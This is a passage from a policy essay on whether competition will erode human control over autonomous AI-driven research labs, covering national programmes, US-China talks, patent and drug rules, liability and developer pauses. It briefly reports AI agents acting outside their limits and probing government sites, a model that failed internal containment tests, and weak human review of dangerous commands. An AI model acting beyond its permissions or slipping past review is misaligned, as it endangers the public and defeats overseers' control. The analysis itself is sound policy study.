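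By November, in interviews marking the programme's first year, he was describing a slower project, a "decade-long endeavor" whose impact was limited by a shortage of money. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years, which would require growth of about 7% a year. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, the latter in computing power, access to models and other contributions. Gil puts national spending on research and development at $1 trillion a year, so even if the partners spent all of this in one year, it would be less than 1% of the total.

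Congress has been less generous than talk of a race would suggest. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year, and both chambers refused. A Senate committee's draft bill allows up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, and lawmakers had not settled the final amount by late November. Sytsma's estimate for getting self-multiplying agents one month earlier is more than a thousand times the White House's request. Members of Congress either don't believe such estimates or don't think the Genesis Mission would bring those agents any closer.

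The White House also proposed to cut the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that the two agencies do different jobs and the country needs both. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis. The size of the proposed cut to the foundation suggests that keeping ahead in science is not the government's only concern.

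### China, Britain and the European Union

China began an official AI-for-science programme well before the Genesis Mission. In March 2023, its science ministry and its main foundation for basic research announced support for AI in fields such as drug development, genetics and new materials. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a broader plan called AI+, with science as the first of six areas. The plan calls for large scientific models, shared data and more intelligent research facilities. It also aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027, but that target covers the whole economy and doesn't measure autonomy in laboratories.

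Chinese researchers have nevertheless built laboratories with considerable autonomy, including AutoDNA in Shanghai. In 2023 a group at the University of Science and Technology of China chose a task for a robotic chemist, which was to make an oxygen-producing catalyst from pieces of Martian meteorite. The robot analysed the material and tested several hundred mixtures, and software used the results to search more than three million possible recipes for the best one.

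Britain has funded autonomous research more directly. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that backs risky research, held a competition for AI scientists, which it defined as systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, and analyse the results. In January 2026 it announced 12 winners from 245 proposals and gave each about £500,000 for nine months' work. That is enough to find out what existing systems can do, but too little for a large automated laboratory. Some winners were from other countries, which suggests the agency cared more about learning how well such systems work than about keeping the technology British.

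The European Union has concentrated on resources that scientists can share. The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025, and in November it launched RAISE, a pilot with about €107 million. RAISE brings together computing power, data, funding and training. An autonomous laboratory could use these resources, but so could a biologist seeking a better prediction of a protein's shape.

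| Programme | Funding for tools | Funding for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (United States) | Simulations, data and design software | Robotic laboratories, research agents and software that runs accelerators |
| DARPA's contract with Medra (United States) | Not the main purpose | Software that chooses and refines experiments |
| AI+ (China) | Scientific models and shared data | Possibly, through more intelligent research facilities |
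| ARIA's competition (Britain) | Not the main purpose | Systems that run the whole research cycle |
| RAISE (European Union) | Computing power, data and training | No separate programme |

### Whether one programme responds to another

These programmes could be evidence of a race or separate reactions to the same progress in AI, and the order of events fits both explanations. China's first programme came in 2023. A White House plan of July 2025 called for investment in automated laboratories, the Chinese AI+ plan followed a month later, and Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November. But American officials had settled on AI-enabled science before China published AI+, and China had started two years before that. Governments that had all just seen AlphaFold succeed might have funded similar programmes without any rivals.

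The evidence for a race would be stronger if a government had raised its spending or removed a limit and cited a rival's move as the reason. American officials come close when they cite China to justify speed, but they are also asking Congress for money, and a foreign threat helps justify any budget. None of the programmes described here shows a government dropping a human approval step because a rival had done so. The British and European programmes are even weaker evidence, since their budgets seem too small for an attempt to overtake the United States or China.

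Rivalry is much easier to see in the dispute over computer chips. In November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology, and within days China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The dispute could leave Chinese institutes with fewer chips and so fewer research agents, and Chinese leaders who feared losing access altogether might want to automate as much as possible beforehand.

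Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that spreads AI most effectively through its research and industry will gain the advantage, even if another country builds the best systems. If he is right, a government may gain more by giving good tools to ten thousand ordinary laboratories than by building ten autonomous ones. Spreading tools depends on training, usable data and links between universities and companies, all of which are compatible with confinement.

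Ding's argument weakens the case for rushing to autonomy but doesn't remove it. A few advanced laboratories could still matter a great deal if they produced a new weapon or a defense against one. The pressure on governments therefore seems strongest in military research, where a small lead could be decisive and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a rival has kept to its limits.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

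On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced regular talks with China on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' statements, which nearly match apart from the name. The two governments agreed to meet again in November and create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

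On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report. This is the closest the talks have come to confinement, but sharing methods doesn't oblige either country to use them.

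Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called on both countries to ensure AI stays under human control. Neither account mentions laboratories, so an army could keep its promise about military action and still let software choose every experiment used to develop a new explosive.

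The leaders also disagreed about AI rules. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. The article adds that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. An agreement not to automate certain research would be harder to reach, because each side would need a way to check the other's laboratories without learning its secrets.

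The channel could still reduce the danger from autonomous research. If an agent broke into a foreign computer system or caused an accident that affected another country, a quick warning might stop that country's government from treating it as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, names unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

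## Laws, liability and safety pauses that slow autonomy

The argument from competition fails if outside restraints keep firms from handing research to autonomous systems, however much they would gain by it. Drug development is subject to several such restraints, from the first idea to the pharmacy, but most of them don't regulate any of the four limits that make up confinement.

### Research outside the AI Act

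The European Union's AI Act is one of the most far-reaching AI laws, but it doesn't cover most drug discovery. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems and models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) also exempts research on AI systems that are not yet on sale or in use. Shortly before the Act entered into force in 2024, EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, expected it to exempt companies that use AI to discover and develop drugs, according to Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules*.

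It is somewhat unclear which systems meet the "sole purpose" condition. The Chalmers system for studying yeast easily does, but GPT-5 and Claude don't because their developers built them for all kinds of work. A laboratory that runs on one of these models would have to argue that its own software is a separate system built only for research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* lists ways developers might abuse the exemptions, such as moving a system offshore, adding live data to a simulation or splitting a model across several systems. These examples are hypothetical, and a drug company would have little reason to copy them. The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and its list of these uses doesn't include drug discovery.

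The AI Act's preamble, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says research should still follow recognised ethical standards and the rest of EU law, which includes rules on animal experiments, genetically modified microbes and dangerous chemicals. Those rules can stop a dangerous experiment, but they rarely distinguish between one chosen by a scientist and one chosen by a program. A company could therefore give up all four limits in early research without breaking the AI Act, so the Act contains little that competition could weaken at that stage.

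### Who invented the molecule

Patent law is a stronger constraint on autonomous discovery because it can deny a patent on the result. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a drinks container and an emergency light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the appeals court that handles American patent cases held that only natural persons can be inventors.

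The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or databases. The inventor is the person who conceived the invention, and their idea must have been definite enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

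If a scientist asks an autonomous laboratory only for a drug that blocks a certain enzyme, and the software comes up with the molecule, a rival could argue in court that no human conceived the invention and the patent is invalid. If the scientist had chosen the molecule's structure, using robots to make and test it would not matter. Similarly, in the 1994 case behind the USPTO's test, Burroughs Wellcome kept five patents on using the drug AZT against HIV because its staff already had the idea before government scientists ran important tests.

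The rule therefore protects some human choice of what to make but lets software run the experiments. Its effect is less clear when a person picks one molecule from thirty that an AI proposed. The guidance allows AI to generate ideas and still count as a tool, but doesn't specify how much the person must add. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) concludes that companies need to document the human contribution.

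A small risk of losing the patent could change a firm's decision. In the two-firm patent race described earlier, a firm with accident costs of 10 can expect 60 if it alone uses an autonomous system, compared with 50 if it stays confined. If a court would void its patent with probability v, the firm can expect 70 × (1 − v) − 10, which falls below 50 once v passes about 14%. But the firm can probably reduce that risk cheaply by having a chemist study the leading candidates, settle on a structure and record the reasons. Software would still choose hundreds of experiments before the chemist made that one decision near the end of the search.

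The USPTO also does little to check who actually made an invention. It presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and it tells examiners to reject applications that list an AI system as an inventor. A firm that names a scientist will usually get its patent, and whether the scientist really invented the drug will come up only if the drug becomes valuable enough for a rival to sue.

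International rivalry has already affected how the US patent office applies the inventorship rule. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025) reports that the new guidance implements a presidential order on American leadership in AI. It replaced stricter-sounding guidance from February 2024. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the law did not change, but they describe a shift in emphasis, with the office encouraging examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents.

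Companies can also protect some discoveries without naming an inventor. A materials firm can keep its recipe secret instead of applying for a patent. American law delays generic copies of a new chemical drug for about five years even if no patent covers it, which is much shorter than a patent term but still worth a lot for a successful drug.

### Evidence that regulators will accept

Rules written for AI begin to matter when a company has to convince a regulator that its drug is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery, or office uses that don't affect patients or the reliability of a study.

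The draft has seven steps. A company states the question it wants to answer, defines the AI model's role in answering it and assesses the risk of relying on the model. It then plans tests of the model's credibility, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. For example, a model that predicts liver damage would need much stronger tests if it were the only reason for skipping an animal study than if it were one of several pieces of evidence.

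None of this directly protects any of the four limits. An agent could plan and run every safety test itself, and the FDA would still ask whether the results were credible. But the draft does make it harder to rely on a system whose mistakes nobody can find, and people who checked the work along the way could help answer the FDA's questions.

The FDA draft's recommendations are not binding, and the US health department's database still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

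In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for using AI to develop drugs. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes an approach that matches precautions to risk throughout a product's life. The principles are voluntary, but cooperation between the agencies makes it harder for a company to play the two off against each other. If both eventually demand the same evidence, neither the US nor the EU can attract drug companies by requiring less evidence about AI.

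European guidance may also come to cover research closer to drug discovery. According to EMA (2026), the proposed EU Biotech Act would require the agency to write AI guidance for several stages of drug development, including preclinical research, the laboratory and animal work done before human trials. The agency planned to start on the guidance before lawmakers adopted the act.

Competing firms can't easily get around this restraint, because they all need the regulator's permission and a rejected application could delay them by far more time than an autonomous laboratory saves. They can still lobby for easier rules, but easier rules don't always favour autonomy. For example, National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes a September rule that replaces many references to animal studies in the FDA's regulations with a broader term that includes computer modelling. The rule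 adds no new tests, and it could help companies that use a confined model to predict whether a drug is toxic. It will take effect on 4 February 2027 unless serious objections lead the FDA to withdraw it.

### Manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for medicine factories, requires a company to first validate its procedure, which means showing that it reliably produces good medicine. The company must then assess any change to the procedure before making it. But a self-driving laboratory may change its procedure after every result. *Self-Driving Labs in Pharma* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, warns buyers to resolve this conflict before they expand their use of such systems.

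In July 2025, European regulators, working with an international network of medicine inspectors called PIC/S, proposed rules for AI in a draft called *Annex 22*. Under the draft, a model used for critical tasks, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, should not keep learning while it works and should always give the same output for the same input. The draft excludes large language models from these tasks. In less critical work, a qualified person has to make sure that a language model's output is suitable.

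The draft allows automated decisions and mainly restricts systems that change how they work. A fixed image-recognition model could reject cracked vials without anyone approving each decision, provided the company had tested it thoroughly and it did at least as well as the process it replaced. Because software can't revise the manufacturing process on its own, the draft comes closest of the four limits to ensuring that people choose the next step.

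Strict manufacturing rules may move autonomy into earlier research without reducing it much. A company could let a self-driving laboratory search for a better way to make a drug, then validate the best process it finds and keep it unchanged in the factory.

The draft sets stricter requirements for human review than many laboratories do. A company may test a model less thoroughly if people check its output, but it then has to train those people and monitor their performance as it would for any other manual process. For important decisions, the reviewers may have to check every output.

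A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why monitoring matters. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, advised a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of departures from procedure. Each rating looked reasonable, and staff approved them all. But a review of several months' ratings showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one packaging site as high risk, although some should have been rated that way. The company had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, and the tool gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find words such as "sterile". The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it describes an error that even attentive reviewers might miss when checking one rating at a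 time.

Drug companies want looser rules for language models than the European Medicines Agency (EMA) proposed in its draft Annex 22. The agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft, and in February 2026 industry associations asked to be allowed to use language models in critical work under strict risk controls. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) shows that regulators responded by asking experts, for a summer workshop, how the annex could accommodate models that keep learning or give variable answers. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from the industry federation EFPIA on that topic. Regulators also asked whether using models for some critical decisions would remain too dangerous whatever guardrails a company installed. That question may also apply to guardrails like the proposed Scientist AI.

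In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) doubts that the exclusion of language models will survive. Drapeau points out that the draft never mentions agents, although an agent that runs on a language model would fall under the exclusion. The agency had aimed to finish the text by the end of 2026, and it was still a draft on 4 November.

Replacing the exclusion of one type of model with guardrails might protect patients better if companies had to pass tests of human review. Drapeau suggests testing whether a particular reviewer, working with a particular version of a system, can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The result would depend on whether regulators insisted on this evidence when companies said that collecting it took too long.

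Existing law punishes some careless uses of AI. Drapeau reports that the FDA sent a company a warning letter in April 2026 because it had used AI-generated specifications and production records that its quality staff had not adequately reviewed. The company remained responsible for the content of those documents.

### Where the rules leave a gap

| Stage | Restraint | Status in late 2026 | Limit it protects | How competition could weaken it |
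|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | EU AI Act | In force, with a research exemption | None | Little to weaken |
| Discovery | Human inventor for an American patent | In force, but examiners have instructions to be flexible | Some human choice of what to make | Governments can ask fewer questions, and firms can keep people's role small |
| Evidence for approval | FDA draft and joint principles | Not binding | None directly | Firms can lobby but can't avoid the regulator |
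| Manufacturing | Validated procedures and draft Annex 22 | Validation is binding, but the annex was still a draft in November | Human choice of changes to the process | Industry is asking for exceptions |

Rules on AI seem weakest where autonomy saves the most time. In the earlier 12-year example, removing the wait for scientists saved 1.75 years. All of that came from the three years of laboratory cycles, which neither the AI Act nor the FDA's draft covers. The rules are much stricter for clinical trials, where autonomy saves little time.

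The gap is narrower for AI in general. For example, AI helped Sanofi skip a dose-finding study well after the discovery stage, and this didn't require software to control anything. Firms with good confined tools can therefore save time in stages where regulators will examine the results.

There is also a good reason for lighter rules in discovery. Later tests can catch a useless molecule before it harms anyone, so requiring approval of every early experiment would slow research without making patients much safer. But those tests do not protect technicians from a synthesis that goes wrong, or people outside the laboratory from an escaped microbe.

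### Liability, insurance and reproducible results

Liability can reach accidents that drug regulators don't deal with. In American law, courts often judge carelessness with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Inattentive review also weakens the legal reason for keeping people involved. Suppose human approval of experiments costs a laboratory $100,000 a year, and without it there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $50 million of damage. If reviewers would catch 80% of the dangerous plans, approval prevents an expected loss of $400,000 a year, and dropping it would be negligent. If they would catch only 13.6%, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, approval prevents an expected loss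 of $68,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so dropping it would be easier to defend in court.

Competition could lower the standard of care further if nearly every laboratory dropped its approval steps, because a defendant could argue that it followed normal practice. Courts don't have to accept that argument. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losses in a storm because the boats lacked working radios to receive weather reports, although most tugs had none.

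A new EU directive on product liability makes some claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. An AI developer that could be liable for accidents may refuse dangerous laboratory work or require its customers to approve certain actions. Proving what caused the damage can still be difficult, particularly if an illness appears years after exposure.

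Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) warns that companies could face product liability and fraud claims over clinical trial data distorted by AI. The firm, which advises companies on such risks, regards review by a qualified person as the main legal protection. This gives companies more reason to keep people involved in preparing evidence than in choosing early experiments.

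Insurance would turn the risk of a rare accident into a regular cost. In the example above, an insurer would need at least $500,000 a year to cover a 1% chance of a $50 million loss. Good reviewers would cut the expected loss to $100,000, and the savings on the premium would exceed the cost of the reviewers. Insurers have few accidents to base their estimates on, so they might charge much more or refuse cover. If the law made insurance compulsory, a start-up would also have to pay in advance for damage it couldn't afford afterwards. Insurance therefore raises the private cost of autonomy, which had to reach 20 in the two-firm patent race to keep both firms confined.

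Customers can raise the cost by demanding results they can reproduce. Crowell & Moring point out that small input changes can change an AI system's answer, which makes its work hard to repeat. King expects automation to make science more reproducible and wants complete records of how each result came about. Both can be right, because a robot can repeat an experiment very precisely and record every step, while a language model asked the same question twice may choose different experiments.

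A company that buys a molecule mainly needs it to work again in its own laboratory. It can test that without knowing why software chose the molecule, so buyers who demand reproducible results penalise false claims and poor records more than autonomy. Autonomous laboratories that keep good records may even have an advantage over scientists with untidy notebooks.

### Pauses by AI developers

Leading AI companies are a test of whether rivals will hold back when no law requires it. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after agents had acted outside their limits, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After further incidents in September, it paused other training and testing of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported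 in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

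These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition always wins. Both companies gave up time in a fast-moving market, and OpenAI gave up a product launch. But they acted after their systems had already misbehaved, when carrying on could have brought more accidents, lawsuits and stricter laws. Even a selfish firm may pause in that position. The known pauses in August also lasted only weeks, so the companies gave up much less than they would under a permanent limit.

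Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its written commitment to pause. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Because the new condition refers to competitors, this is unusually direct evidence of rivalry weakening a safety commitment. It fits Grace's game in which each player's best choice is to copy the other, since holding back alone gives up the lead without removing the danger.

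Six months later Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. A company that avoids promising in advance to stop for as long as necessary may still stop briefly when something goes wrong. This suggests that competition will make permanent approval steps harder for a laboratory to keep than a rule to suspend an agent after an accident. But such a rule helps only if the first accident is small enough to learn from.

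If a developer pauses and withholds a model, laboratories that rely on it have to wait or choose another. Exin switched models when two Claude models refused to operate on its mouse. One developer's caution may therefore protect little while laboratories can easily replace a model that refuses a task with one that will do it.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists jointly showed restraint in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

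In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but no violation came to light.

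Several things made the moratorium easier to keep than a ban on autonomous research would be. Few laboratories had mastered the methods, and some of the people asking for restraint were leaders of the field who were giving up their own experiments. American researchers also depended on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They competed mainly to publish first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. A company that lets software choose its experiments can keep that secret, and governments would have the same trouble detecting violations if the US-China dialogue ever covered laboratories.

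The request was also narrow and temporary. Scientists could continue most of their work and expected a meeting to decide what came next. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The NIH issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested the early fears had been exaggerated.

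Commercial competition was only beginning. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech started in 1976. The NIH's rules bound researchers it funded, while private companies followed them voluntarily.

In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing other labs to copy the insulin gene. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before the NIH had certified it under those rules. They were still the first to publish, even though, by their account, they destroyed the material when they learned of the problem and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.
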